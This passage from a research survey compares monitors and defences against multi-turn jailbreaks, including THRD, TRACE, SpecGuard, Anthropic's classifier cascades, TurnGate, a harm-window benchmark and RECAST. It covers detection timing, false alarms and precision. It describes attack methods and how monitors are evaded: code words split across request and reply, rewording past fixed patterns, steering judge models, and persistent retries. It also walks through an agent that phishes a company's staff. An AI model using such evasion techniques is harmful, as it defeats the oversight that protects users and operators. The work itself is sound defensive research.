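| Qwen2.5-7B | X-Teaming | 98–100% | 1.3–4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Tempest | 84–90% | 0.5–2.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | X-Teaming | 87–92% | 0.2–1.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | Tempest | 73–85% | 0.6–1.0% |

Two other defences, PROACT and SAGE, judged each exchange separately. They kept Tempest's success rate below 7%, so Tempest leaves plenty of evidence in single messages. But X-Teaming succeeded against them 17% to 86% of the time.

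Against X-Teaming on Llama-3-8B, THRD's message rating alone reduced the attack's success from 87% to 33%, and adding the history and reply verdicts reduced it to 1.6%. The order of the earlier turns seems to matter much less than their content. When the historical analyser received them in random order, Tempest's success rose only from 0.7% to 1.3% on Qwen and from 0.8% to 1.2% on Llama.

The evidence on false alarms is weaker. XSTest is a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process. Without a defence, Qwen refused 9.6% of them and Llama 16.0%. THRD raised these rates to 12.4% and 18.8%. But XSTest consists of single prompts, so it does not test the rules most likely to cause false alarms for an innocent user in a long conversation. *THRD* attributes the false alarms mainly to keywords in the newest message and not to how the system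 accumulates risk, although a single prompt leaves almost nothing to accumulate.

### TRACE's two readings of a conversation

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trains the assistant to make the judgement itself. Its version of Llama 3.1 8B writes a structured assessment of the conversation before each reply, so TRACE is not a separate monitor.

The assessment begins with a list of manipulation cues. The model chooses from eleven, including claims of authority, gradual escalation, splitting up a task and exploiting an earlier refusal. It then writes two interpretations of what the user wants, one innocent and one adversarial, and rates the plausibility of each from 1 to 10. Miah and colleagues added this step because a reasoning model can settle on one interpretation too early and then merely justify it. Finally, the model gives the conversation a score that determines how it replies:

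| Score | Assessment | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benign request | Answer fully |
| 2 | Sensitive but benign request | Answer fully |
| 3 | Conversation heading in a harmful direction | Engage within limits |
| 4 | Disguised request for something harmful | Refuse |
| 5 | Overtly harmful request | Refuse |

Telling 2 from 4 is difficult because a crime novelist and someone using fiction as a cover may ask the same question. The model has to use the rest of the conversation to decide which is more likely.

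The training data contained 4,000 attacks generated by five automated methods and 3,000 innocent conversations, 2,400 on ordinary topics and 600 on sensitive ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote example assessments, which Llama first learned to imitate. Llama was then trained with rewards for matching the reference score and cues and for replying accordingly. The penalty for missing the reference score by one point was twice as large when Llama's score was too low as when it was too high.

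Miah and colleagues tested TRACE on seven attack methods and 120 harmful requests that they had kept out of training. Average attack success fell from 74.9% for the original Llama to 14.5% with TRACE. It was 31.4% with STAIR, an existing reasoning-based defence, and 55.1% with a version of Llama Guard 3 adapted to conversations. TRACE was also far less likely than STAIR to refuse harmless requests. On two sets of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, TRACE answered 93.3% fully, compared with 93.0% for the original model and 53.1% for STAIR.

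Two of the seven methods did not appear in the training data. Success fell from 81% to 20% for one of them, FITD, and from 48% to 19% for the other. These lower rates are close to those for the most successful methods in the training data, so TRACE had probably learned more than the style of particular attacks. The same training reduced average attack success on another model, Qwen3-8B, from 77.0% to 13.8%.

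As with THRD, the refusal tests used single prompts. But Miah and colleagues report that TRACE found almost no manipulation cues in innocent multi-turn conversations, while the share of attack turns with at least one cue rose from 4% at the first turn to 85% by the seventh. They conclude that the cues indicate manipulation rather than sensitive subjects. That would follow only if the innocent conversations covered sensitive subjects, and the innocent conversations used for training mostly did not. The rise to 85% may also be partly a selection effect. Some attack methods stop once they succeed, so attacks that TRACE had recognised make up a larger share of those still running at the seventh turn.

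### SpecGuard's written rules

*SpecGuard* describes a monitor that checks the conversation against ten written rules about sequences of events, rather than making an overall judgement of the user's intent. The rules are in linear temporal logic, a notation engineers also use to specify what a robot or a self-driving car must never do.

For each exchange, SpecGuard records which of 15 facts are true. Examples are that the user has stated a harmful goal, that the user has asked the assistant to continue, and that the reply contains step-by-step detail. No single fact is a violation. Four of the rules describe forbidden combinations within one exchange, and six describe combinations across two consecutive exchanges. One of the six forbids the following:

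> The user states a harmful goal. In the next exchange, the user asks the assistant to continue, and the assistant gives specific, substantive help without effectively refusing.

In the notation, this is

$$\mathbf{F}\bigl(\text{harmful goal} \wedge \mathbf{X}(\text{continuation} \wedge Q)\bigr),$$

where $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some point", $\mathbf{X}$ means "in the next exchange", and $Q$ stands for the specific help without a refusal. To check this rule, the monitor only has to remember whether the previous exchange contained a harmful goal. For links across longer gaps, some of the 15 facts summarise the history, such as whether an earlier turn established the goal that the user now refers to.

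A rule can be triggered only if the model gives a helpful reply, so a harmful request that the model refuses never sets off an alarm. In live use, SpecGuard checks each reply before releasing it.

The tests covered 10,075 conversations. For comparison, each of four guard models classified every exchange separately and flagged the conversation if it rated any exchange unsafe.

| Test set | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 | F1, single-exchange rules only | F1, best competitor |
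|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 98.4% | 2.8% | 0.981 | 0.975 | 0.759 |
| SafeDialBench, English | 96.9% | 10.7% | 0.942 | 0.899 | 0.652 |
| SafeMTData | 90.7% | 3.6% | 0.939 | 0.877 | 0.717 |

The rules that span two exchanges clearly helped on the last two sets. On SafeMTData, they caught 184 more attacks and added five false alarms. But the single-exchange rules already beat every competitor by a wide margin, so most of SpecGuard's lead comes from how it recognises the facts rather than how it handles time.

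SpecGuard finds the facts for its temporal rules using 52 fixed text patterns in English and Chinese. Its results are surprising because Corll's firewall, which also matched phrases, caught none of the Crescendo-style attacks. SpecGuard has the advantage of reading the replies, where harmful detail is easier to spot. Its patterns may also happen to suit the phrasing of these test sets. For example, all the attacks in SafeMTData come from one automated method and could easily share phrases. SpecGuard's developers wrote the patterns using other collections, so they did not copy them from the test conversations. Still, a user who words the same request unexpectedly could escape a fixed pattern, and the temporal rules would then have no facts to work with.

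A shop could write its own rule, such as that the assistant must never issue a late refund unless a manager has already approved it. The logic is simple, but it is hard to establish from the text whether a manager approved the refund, because a text pattern would have to distinguish a manager's approval from the assistant's own note that the case qualifies. The shop would do better to check its approval records, which a customer cannot change by talking to the assistant.

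### Judging a reply together with the request

Another approach is to judge each reply in the context of the conversation that produced it. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first generation checked the user's input and the model's output separately. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that testers found ways to make the input and output each look harmless alone, for instance by having the model answer in code words defined only in the request.

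*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two checks with an exchange classifier, which uses the conversation as context. It assesses the request first, then the reply a few tokens at a time as the model writes it, and can stop the reply partway through.

Human testers attacked both systems to measure the change. A serious vulnerability was an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older system and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, so the rate fell by more than half. With counts this small, the drop could be due to chance. At the old rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The exchange classifier also cost 50% more to run.

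### Cascades

A cascade reduces computation by using a lightweight classifier to check everything and a more accurate one to check only what the first flags. Many false alarms from the first classifier are acceptable because each leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the accurate one and passed on about 10% of the traffic. The average cost per exchange was therefore

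$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

of the cost of using the accurate classifier for everything. The cheap classifier accounted for 77% of the total, because it had to run every time. Compared with the original exchange classifier, the whole system was 5.4 times cheaper, but a factor of 3 came from updating the accurate classifier and only the remaining 1.8 from the cascade.

The drawback is that an attack succeeds if either classifier misses it. If the first classifier sends 95% of attacks to the second, and the second catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. In practice, testers found vulnerabilities at about the same rate as with the exchange classifier alone. But experts working outside the bounty programme, with automated tools and considerable effort, found attacks that worked across the forbidden questions.

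The final version replaces the lightweight classifier with a probe, a simple formula that estimates harmfulness from Claude's internal activity while it generates a reply. Claude has to compute this activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the decision combines both scores. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. Together, the three systems that judge whole exchanges had eight in 993,000 attempts, whereas the old rate would have produced about 19. This is much better evidence of an improvement than any of the three results alone, although the rewards and questions changed between tests.

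Anthropic ran the final system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 without letting it block anything. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from its original classifiers' 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older system flagged only 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems flagged slightly less than the final one.

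The 0.05% is a share of all traffic and may include real attacks, so it is not strictly a false-positive rate. It also applies to a narrow group of subjects that few users discuss, so a monitor for manipulation in general would probably flag much more.

To detect manipulation over many turns, the first stage of a cascade must process some of the earlier conversation. If it reads only the newest message, a conversation like the refund example never reaches the second stage. A probe avoids this problem because Claude's internal activity reflects the whole conversation. Anthropic argues that this activity is much harder for users to manipulate than the final output. The earlier finding about Crescendo gives some reason to doubt this, since by the end of those conversations the models represented harmful replies more like benign text. Cunningham and colleagues do not report separate results for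 gradual escalation.

### Cost, explanations and dependence on the judge

The approaches differ more in cost and in the explanations they provide than their accuracy figures suggest.

| Approach | Running cost | Material a reviewer can examine | Main dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with a prompt | 43–317 ms per turn for the four in the *DeepContext* test | The model's stated reasons, if requested | The model and the prompt |
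| *THRD* | 15–22 seconds per exchange | One rating, two verdicts and a formula | The model answering three prompts |
| TRACE | About 250 extra tokens on innocent turns and 520 during attacks | Cues, two interpretations and a score | Assessments by Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| *SpecGuard* | 14 ms per exchange, without a graphics processor | The rule, the exchanges and the matching text | 52 text patterns |
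| Anthropic's final cascade | About 1% more computing | Two scores | Synthetic training data and access to the model's internal activity |

THRD is too slow for most live chats. Its historical analyser takes most of the time because it reasons about the full conversation after each message. The test ran on a single consumer graphics card, so THRD would be faster on better hardware. SpecGuard's 14 milliseconds is an average with four processes sharing the work, which implies about 55 milliseconds of processing per exchange. Even at 55 milliseconds, SpecGuard is hundreds of times faster than THRD.

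SpecGuard also gives the most useful explanations. A reviewer can see which words matched and rerun the rule to get the same result. In a check on 5,000 artificial sequences of facts, all 1,652 explanations reproduced their alarms. This confirms that the verdict follows from the facts, but not that the text patterns identified the facts correctly. TRACE's written assessment is easier to read and covers more kinds of evidence, but it may not be what caused the decision. Miah and colleagues themselves cite research showing that a model's reasoning can be a justification for an answer that was already determined.

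A language model that reviews a transcript also reads any instructions the user has put there. Miah and colleagues warn that someone who knows TRACE's format could try to influence the assessment, and *THRD* acknowledges that attacks designed around its prompts might work better. An exchange classifier also reads the user's text, but it returns only a score. SpecGuard doesn't follow instructions in the text, though people who know the patterns it looks for could avoid them.

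The success rates also depend on the judge. GPT-4o judged which attacks succeeded against THRD. Miah and colleagues used GPT-5.2 together with each attack's own judging method, and Kuo and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the reply received the most harmful of ten grades. X-Teaming succeeded 20.8% of the time against TRACE and at most 4.0% against THRD, but the tests used different judges, requests and versions of the attack, so these figures do not show that THRD is the stronger defence.

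## Deciding at which turn to intervene

Recall measures the share of attacks that a monitor flags at any point, however late. A shop gains little from a flag raised after it has lost the money. An operator needs to know whether a conversation is manipulative, the first turn at which a reader could tell, and the last turn at which intervening would still prevent the harm.

In the refund example, the customer's first four messages could all come from someone preparing an honest application to a manager. The fifth relies on an approval that doesn't exist, so this is the earliest a monitor could tell that something is wrong. The bot issues the refund in its next reply, so the monitor has to act after the fifth message and before the payment.

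In other conversations, the operator has more time to intervene, or none. If the harm comes before the evidence is clear, the operator must either act on weak evidence or accept some harm.

### Mean turns to detection

One measure of speed is mean turns to detection, the average turn at which a detector first flags an attack. It covers only the attacks that the detector catches. *DeepContext* reports it alongside recall:

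| Detector | Recall | Mean turns to detection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 36% | 3.12 |
| DeepContext | 83% | 4.24 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 54% | 4.56 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 57% | 5.03 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 42% | 6.09 |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 11% | 8.00 |

Qwen3Guard appears to detect attacks in the fewest turns, but it missed nearly two-thirds of them. *DeepContext* suggests that Qwen3Guard mainly catches obvious attacks, which lowers its average number of turns to detection because attacks that take longer to recognise are left out of the calculation.

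Suppose one detector catches four of ten attacks, all at turn 3, so its mean detection turn is 3. A second detector catches the same four at turn 3 and four others at turn 6, so its mean is 4.5. The second is at least as fast on every attack, and its mean is higher only because it catches more of them.

A fairer average would include the missed attacks. If each miss counts as seven turns, the median attack length in this test, Qwen3Guard's mean rises to 5.6 and DeepContext's to 4.7, which reverses their order. This adjustment is rough, since the longest attack had 49 turns. It would be better to report the share of all attacks flagged by the end of each turn, because that doesn't require an assumed value for the misses.

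The mean of 4.24 turns also doesn't account for when the harmful reply comes. A flag at turn 4 is in time if the harmful reply comes at turn 6, but too late if it came at turn 3. *DeepContext* argues that the detector can flag a conversation before the user explicitly asks for something harmful, but the mean doesn't show how often this happens.

### The reply that completes the harm

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, define the right moment by what the user has obtained. Their monitor, TurnGate, looks for the earliest exchange at which delivering the model's reply would make the conversation sufficient to enable harm. This exchange is the closure point:

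$$t^* = \min\{t : \mathrm{Suff}(x_t, g) = 1\}.$$

Here $x_t$ is the conversation so far, including the reply that the user has not yet seen, and $g$ is the harmful goal. $\mathrm{Suff}$ equals 1 if a capable person could achieve $g$ with the information in $x_t$. If $\mathrm{Suff}$ never equals 1, $t^*$ is infinite.

The closure point depends on the replies as well as the questions. Two users can ask the same questions, but if the model gives one of them only general advice, that conversation may never reach closure. TurnGate therefore reads each reply before the user sees it, and either passes it or replaces it with a refusal.

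*Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a system that runs three checks before the main model starts writing its reply and a fourth afterwards, which can withhold the reply. Checking first can save the computation needed to generate a reply, but the monitor then has to predict what the reply would contain.

The definition depends on the user's goal $g$, which no monitor can observe. A chemistry student and a would-be poisoner might have the same conversation word for word, but it would reach closure only for the poisoner, because only the poisoner has a harmful goal. TurnGate therefore has to infer the danger from the text.

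### Branching attacks and matched conversations

Shen and colleagues built a dataset of 8,000 attacks and 8,000 innocent conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity. Software generated the attacks by exploring a tree of possible conversations with GPT-5.2. It tried different follow-up questions, pursued the branches with the most promising replies, and returned to an earlier point when the model refused.

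After each reply, a judge model checked whether the software had enough information to achieve its harmful goal. If so, the conversation ended, and that exchange became the labelled closure point. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked that the information was sufficient at that point but not one exchange earlier.

The innocent conversations are hard negatives. Each starts from a harmless question that shares technical vocabulary with the harmful ones, and the software keeps asking over several exchanges until it gets a full answer. A complete final answer alone is therefore not a sign of an attack.

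Shen and colleagues kept all 20 conversations generated from each starting question in the same part of the data, so the test used questions that were not in TurnGate's training data. But the roughly 1,200 attacks in the test cover only 60 of the 400 harmful goals, so they are less varied than 1,200 attacks with separate goals would be.

TurnGate is a version of Qwen3-4B, a small language model. It was first trained on individual exchanges labelled "pass" or "block", with more weight on the more serious mistakes. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for blocking at closure and penalised it for blocking too early, missing closure or stopping a benign conversation.

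### How well TurnGate timed its blocks

| Monitor | Innocent conversations blocked | Attacks blocked at closure | Attacks blocked early | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 16.6% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 16.0% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| Same base model, trained on whole-conversation labels | 39.1% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.2, reading only the user's messages | 35.2% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
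| GPT-5.2, reading the replies too | 17.4% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 13.7% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

TurnGate stopped 82% of the attacks by the closure point, far more than any other monitor with a similar false alarm rate. It also blocked one in six innocent conversations. The innocent conversations in the test resembled attacks, so the false alarm rate for ordinary traffic should be lower, but a chemistry teacher or security student might have many conversations like them.

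Reinforcement learning made TurnGate better at recognising attacks, since misses fell by 20 percentage points while the block rate for innocent conversations hardly changed. It didn't improve the timing of the blocks. Early blocks rose by 13 points and blocks at closure by only 7, so the share of blocked attacks that were blocked exactly at closure fell from 55% to 50%. The table therefore doesn't really support Shen and colleagues' claim that the gain came from more accurate timing.

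How much early blocks matter is debatable. Blocking an attacker early harms no innocent person, but an innocent user could have sent the same opening messages. The innocent conversations in the test match the attacks in subject but not in their openings, so the 16.6% figure may understate the problem for innocent users whose conversations begin exactly as an attack does.

The labels made a large difference. The version trained only on whole-conversation labels missed 8.9% of attacks, but it blocked 39% of innocent conversations and usually acted too soon. It had learned which conversations were attacks but not when they became dangerous. Labels for individual exchanges were not enough on their own, since a version that used them but gave every mistake equal weight missed 74% of attacks.

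GPT-5.2 missed almost twice as many attacks when it had the replies as when it had only the user's messages, but its prompt also changed, which weakens this evidence against reading the replies. It judged the purpose of the whole sequence when it had only the user's messages, but with the replies it judged whether the current exchange produced harmful content. That is the wrong test when the harm is spread over several exchanges.

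TurnGate did much worse against a persistent attacker. In live tests where the attack software could change its approach after each block, it succeeded on 26% of the harmful goals within five attempts and on almost 68% within 25. TurnGate still did better than the best competing defence that Shen and colleagues mention, which let through about 77% within 25 attempts.

The monitor also lost accuracy on unfamiliar subjects. A version trained on chemistry missed 50% of cybersecurity attacks, compared with 21% for a version trained on cybersecurity. The cybersecurity version missed 41% of chemistry attacks, compared with 12% for the chemistry version. On their own subjects, the two versions missed about as many attacks as the combined version but blocked only 7% and 3% of innocent conversations, compared with its 17%. An operator with a few well-defined risks might therefore do better with a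 separate monitor for each.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the closure point is an estimate, because it depends on the judge model and on what the attacker already knows. An experienced chemist needs fewer answers than a beginner. The idea also works better when the harm comes from information than when it comes from an action. In the kettle example, the harm is a payment the bot makes, and the customer learns nothing dangerous.

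### The harm window

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define timing by what an AI agent does. They argue that an attacker's message causes no harm until the agent acts on it. They therefore mark three points in each conversation:

- $E$ is the first message in which the agent commits to any harmful action.
- $O$ is the first message in which it commits to the attacker's overall goal.
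- $O_{\text{exec}}$ is the first tool call at or after $O$, which carries out that goal.

The harm window is $W = [E, O_{\text{exec}}]$. A monitor gets credit if its first flag falls inside the window and none otherwise.

In their worked example, a user splits an attack on a company into small requests and mixes them with harmless ones. The conversation has 72 messages, numbered from 0 to 71, and the window runs from message 25 to message 68.

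| Message | What the agent does | A first flag here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Announces a search for public information about the company | Early |
| 14 | Drafts an email designed to trick staff into revealing passwords | Early |
| 25 | Commits to sending the email | Counts |
| 51 | Logs in to the company's portal as an employee | Counts |
| 67 | Commits to sending stolen financial data to the attacker | Counts |
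| 68 | Makes the tool call that sends the data | Counts |
| 71 | Reports that it has finished | Late |

Because only the first flag matters, a monitor that raises an alarm at message 1 gets nothing for raising another at message 25.

This scoring gives the same credit to flags inside the window that differ greatly in how much harm they can prevent. By message 67, the agent has already collected employees' passwords and used them, so a flag there can prevent only the final theft. It earns the same credit as a flag at message 25, which could have prevented the collection and use of the passwords as well. A flag at message 68 helps only if the system holds the tool call until the monitor has finished.

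### Good detection with poor timing

The benchmark contains about 6,200 conversations, or traces, in which an agent uses tools. Some contain decomposition attacks and others contain prompt injections, where the harmful instruction arrives in a tool's output. Google's Gemma 4 wrote the agents' messages for the decomposition attacks and continued recorded agent runs for the injections. It also simulated the tools, so no real system was involved.

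Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations, mainly to compare content-framed and action-framed monitors. A content-framed monitor judges whether the requests or other material in the conversation look malicious. An action-framed monitor judges whether the agent's current action is malicious, using the rest of the conversation as context.

The table gives results for four monitors based on Gemma 4. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The other columns use thresholds that flag at most 10% of innocent conversations.

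| Monitor | AUC, injection | AUC, decomposition | Recall, decomposition | First flag in window, decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's current message only | 0.92 | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| Full conversation, content-framed | 0.52 | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| Full conversation, action-framed | 0.99 | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Selected quotations, action-framed | 0.99 | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

In the last monitor, one model call picks out suspicious quotations from the conversation, and a second call judges only those quotations and the original task.

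On injection, the content-framed monitor, which looks for malicious content, did barely better than chance (AUC 0.52), because every injection trace contains the planted instruction, even the innocent ones, in which the agent ignores it. When the monitor judged the agent's action instead, the AUC rose to 0.99. The better action-framed monitors also timed their flags well, with 90% to 95% in the window.

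Timing was much worse on decomposition attacks. The content-framed monitor had the highest recall and AUC of the four, but its first flag fell inside the window in only one attack in six. Even the monitor with the best timing did so in only half of the attacks. A stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, still reached only 49% on the attacks without interleaved requests when asked about the current action.

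These figures are also slightly inflated, because Pramod and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best timing on the test data. When they repeated the test 500 times with thresholds set in advance on separate innocent conversations, the monitor that used quotations fell to 36% on average, and the other action-framed monitor that read the full conversation fell to 26%. The monitor that read only the current message stayed at 33%, so reading more of the conversation no longer guaranteed better timing.

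### Are early flags mistakes?

Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. With thresholds set in advance, the monitors first flagged at most 3% of attacks after the window had closed, so their low scores depend heavily on where the window starts.

Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a fraudulent message or searching for someone's passwords. Two were on already harmful actions that had been labelled too late. Only one flag involved no harmful content. The labelling rules exclude drafts because an unsent draft harms nobody, but an operator might reasonably want to know that its agent is writing a phishing email.

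Shifting the flag or the scoring window by a few messages also affects the score. The content-framed monitor often flagged the user's request one message before the agent agreed to it. These early flags received no credit because the window always starts with an agent's message. When Pramod and colleagues allowed flags only on the agent's messages, the monitor's score rose from 17% to 41%. Starting the window four messages earlier raised the best monitor's score from 50% to 63%.

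The start of the window is uncertain. In the decomposition attacks, Claude Opus 5 chose the message where the window starts, and a model from another company agreed on the exact message in only 27 of 40 cases.

A better argument for waiting is that the agent may stop without help. The benchmark includes copies of the attacks in which the agent refuses, and in one set it refuses just as it would otherwise have committed to its first harmful action. With most of the models, action-framed monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives, but an operator looking for abusive accounts might want them, because the user was still attempting something harmful.

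The content-framed monitors made the stranger mistake of usually giving the refusal itself a suspicion score of 8 or 9 out of 10. The agent had explained that the requests looked like fraud or some other abuse, and the monitors seem to have treated this explanation as confirmation.

### Forecasting a failure

A monitor can also try to predict harm. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes RECAST, which estimates after each exchange how soon the conversation will become unsafe. It compares the newest exchange with recent and older ones and tracks how the combination changes. It then gives the probability that the conversation will become unsafe at each of the next three exchanges, and the probability that it will stay safe through all three.

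The risk score is the sum of the first three probabilities. If RECAST gives the next three exchanges probabilities of 10%, 20% and 25%, the score is 0.55, which exceeds a threshold of 0.5 and triggers a warning.

In tests on seven kinds of harm, RECAST warned of 88.3% of failures, 2.41 exchanges ahead on average, with false alarms in 12.3% of innocent conversations. The threshold controls the trade-off:

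| Threshold | Failures with a warning | False alarms | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91.8% | 18.6% | 3.32 exchanges |
| 0.7 | 85.7% | 9.8% | 2.07 exchanges |

At the lower threshold, RECAST's warnings came an average of 3.32 exchanges before failure, even though it predicts failure within three exchanges. Many of these warnings must therefore have correctly predicted failure but expected it too soon. The leads may be slightly overstated. In Lin and colleagues' worked example, the warning comes in the fifth exchange and the harmful instructions in the sixth, but they describe the warning as coming two turns ahead.

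Longer conversations gave RECAST more evidence but also more chances to raise a false alarm. In conversations of up to three exchanges, it warned of 79% of failures and raised false alarms in 5% of innocent cases. With eight or more exchanges, these figures rose to 93% and 19%. False alarms also varied by subject, from 2% for misinformation and hate to 25% for privacy violations, so under a single threshold, users would face very different false alarm rates depending on what they discussed.

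The forecasts were much less useful against live attacks. Across four attack methods and three older models, RECAST reduced the attacks' average success rate from 71.5% to 45.9%. If it had warned of 88% of the successful attacks in time, and each warning had stopped the attack, the rate would have fallen to about 8%. Two of the four methods were absent from the training data, but that cannot fully explain the shortfall, because one of the other two still succeeded 47.8% of the time against GPT-4o.

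THRD, which rates the conversation so far without forecasting, did equally well in the same test, at 45.7%. These figures depend heavily on the set-up. X-Teaming succeeded against THRD 45.9% of the time on Llama-3-8B in this test, but at most 1.6% of the time in the test reported in *THRD*.

Acting on a forecast also makes the forecast harder to check, because once the operator stops a conversation, nobody can observe whether it would have become harmful. An operator could avoid this problem by first running the monitor without interventions, as Anthropic did with its final cascade.

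### Responses short of blocking

The best time to intervene depends on what the intervention does. Blocking a conversation by mistake is a serious error, so a block needs strong evidence, which often arrives late, but a milder response can come earlier.

Suppose the probability of manipulation is $p$, the harm would cost $H$, a response prevents a share $e$ of it, and the response costs an innocent user $C$. The expected benefit of the response is

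$$p\,e\,H - (1-p)\,C.$$

Suppose a customer requests a £40 refund, and blocking an honest customer costs the shop £20 in goodwill. Asking about the approval costs only £1 and stops half of the manipulators. Asking is better than simply paying the refund once $p$, the probability of manipulation, exceeds about 5%, and blocking is better than asking only above about 49%. If the shop can also hold the refund until an employee has checked it, this stops every unauthorised payment and costs £3 in goodwill. Ignoring the employee's time, holding the refund is better than asking above about 9% and always better than blocking.

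The example shows why a monitor that can only pass or block is poorly suited to uncertain cases, although the numbers are invented and a detector's score may not be a reliable probability.

**A clarifying question** is only a small inconvenience to an honest user. Shen and colleagues suggest it as an extension of TurnGate, along with removing only the dangerous part of a reply or offering a safe alternative. However, a manipulator can answer with a lie. Asking the kettle customer which manager approved the refund helps only if the shop can check the answer. If the model asks why someone wants certain information, it may have no way to check what they say.

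**A more cautious model** continues the conversation with more care. Kuo and colleagues trained a monitor whose warnings work this way, and Miah and colleagues trained an assistant, TRACE, that can choose to engage within limits. Both systems made attacks succeed less often in tests, whereas the clarifying question is still a proposal.

**Human review** can bring in evidence that the monitor lacks, such as a call to the manager. It prevents harm only if the system holds the reply or action until the reviewer decides, which is easier for a refund than for a live chat. The number of reviewers also limits how sensitive the monitor can be. At 1,000 innocent conversations a day, the 10% limit on false alarms that Pramod and colleagues used would mean up to 100 unnecessary reviews. They also tried a 2% limit, but no threshold could meet it in five of six combinations of monitor and attack type.

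**Reduced tool access** lets the conversation continue while removing the agent's ability to do damage. *DeepContext* proposes restricting a model's privileges and its access to sensitive databases as the risk score rises, though it does not test this. Reducing access does not prevent harmful information in a reply, but it suits agents because most of their harm comes through tools. In the phishing example, suspending the agent's email access at message 14 would count as early under the harm-window measure, but it would have stopped the phishing emails before any employee received one.

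## False alarms and what they cost

A clarifying question or a short delay is a minor inconvenience to an innocent user, but a monitor may subject a great many of them to it. The number depends largely on the base rate of manipulation, which is probably far lower in ordinary traffic than in the tests researchers use to measure detectors.

### One manipulative conversation in a thousand

Suppose a service handles a million conversations, of which one in 1,000 is manipulative. That rate is an assumption, because a provider can't count the manipulation it misses. In testing, the hierarchical detector built by Hu and colleagues had a recall of 92.1% and a false-positive rate of 2.8%. At those rates, it would flag 921 of the 1,000 manipulative conversations and about 27,970 of the 999,000 innocent ones. Only 3.2% of its flags would be correct, compared with 95.9% in the test.

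For a base rate $\pi$, recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$, the formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

Better recall would hardly improve precision. A detector that caught all 1,000 manipulative conversations at the same false-positive rate would have a precision of 3.5%. The false-positive rate matters much more because it applies to 999 times as many conversations as recall does.

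Half the flags are right when true and false flags are equal in number, so that $\pi R = (1-\pi)F$. This gives

$$F = \frac{\pi R}{1-\pi} = \frac{0.001 \times 0.921}{0.999} \approx 0.00092,$$

or one false alarm in about 1,085 innocent conversations. That is 30 times lower than the detector's rate in the test. For nine flags in ten to be right, the rate would have to be about 0.01%.

Anthropic's final cascade would have refused 0.05% of traffic, which suggests that rates this low are possible, at least for a narrow group of topics.

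The result depends heavily on the assumed base rate:

| Manipulative conversations | True flags per million | False flags per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92,100 | 25,200 | 78.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,210 | 27,720 | 24.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 921 | 27,972 | 3.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92 | 27,997 | 0.3% |

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range like this, because operators rarely know the exact base rate. It also suggests checking only interactions that lead to a high-value decision, which can raise the base rate in the checked group. Suppose 20,000 of the million conversations include a request for a late refund, and all 1,000 manipulators are among them. If the shop runs the detector only on these conversations, the base rate is 5%. With unchanged error rates, the detector raises 921 true flags and 532 false ones,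 a precision of 63%. In practice, the false-positive rate would probably rise, because an honest request for a late refund resembles a dishonest one more than small talk does.

### Why F1 scores from different tests cannot be compared

Precision changes with the base rate, so F1 does too. Attacks made up 42% of the conversations in Hu and colleagues' test, 21% in *DeepContext*'s and 5.5% in Corll's test of the peak-plus-accumulation formula. The published F1 scores were 0.94, 0.84 and 0.86, respectively. The table shows each score recalculated at the other two tests' attack shares, with each detector's recall and false-positive rate held fixed.

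| Detector | F1 with 42% attacks | F1 with 21% | F1 with 5.5% | F1 with 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical detector | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Peak plus accumulation | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| DeepContext | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.05 |

The hierarchical detector's published lead over Corll's formula disappears when the results are recalculated with the same share of attacks for both. But the recalculation doesn't correct for how hard the conversations are to classify. Corll built most of the attacks from the kinds of phrases the formula matches, so the result doesn't show that matching phrases is the better method.

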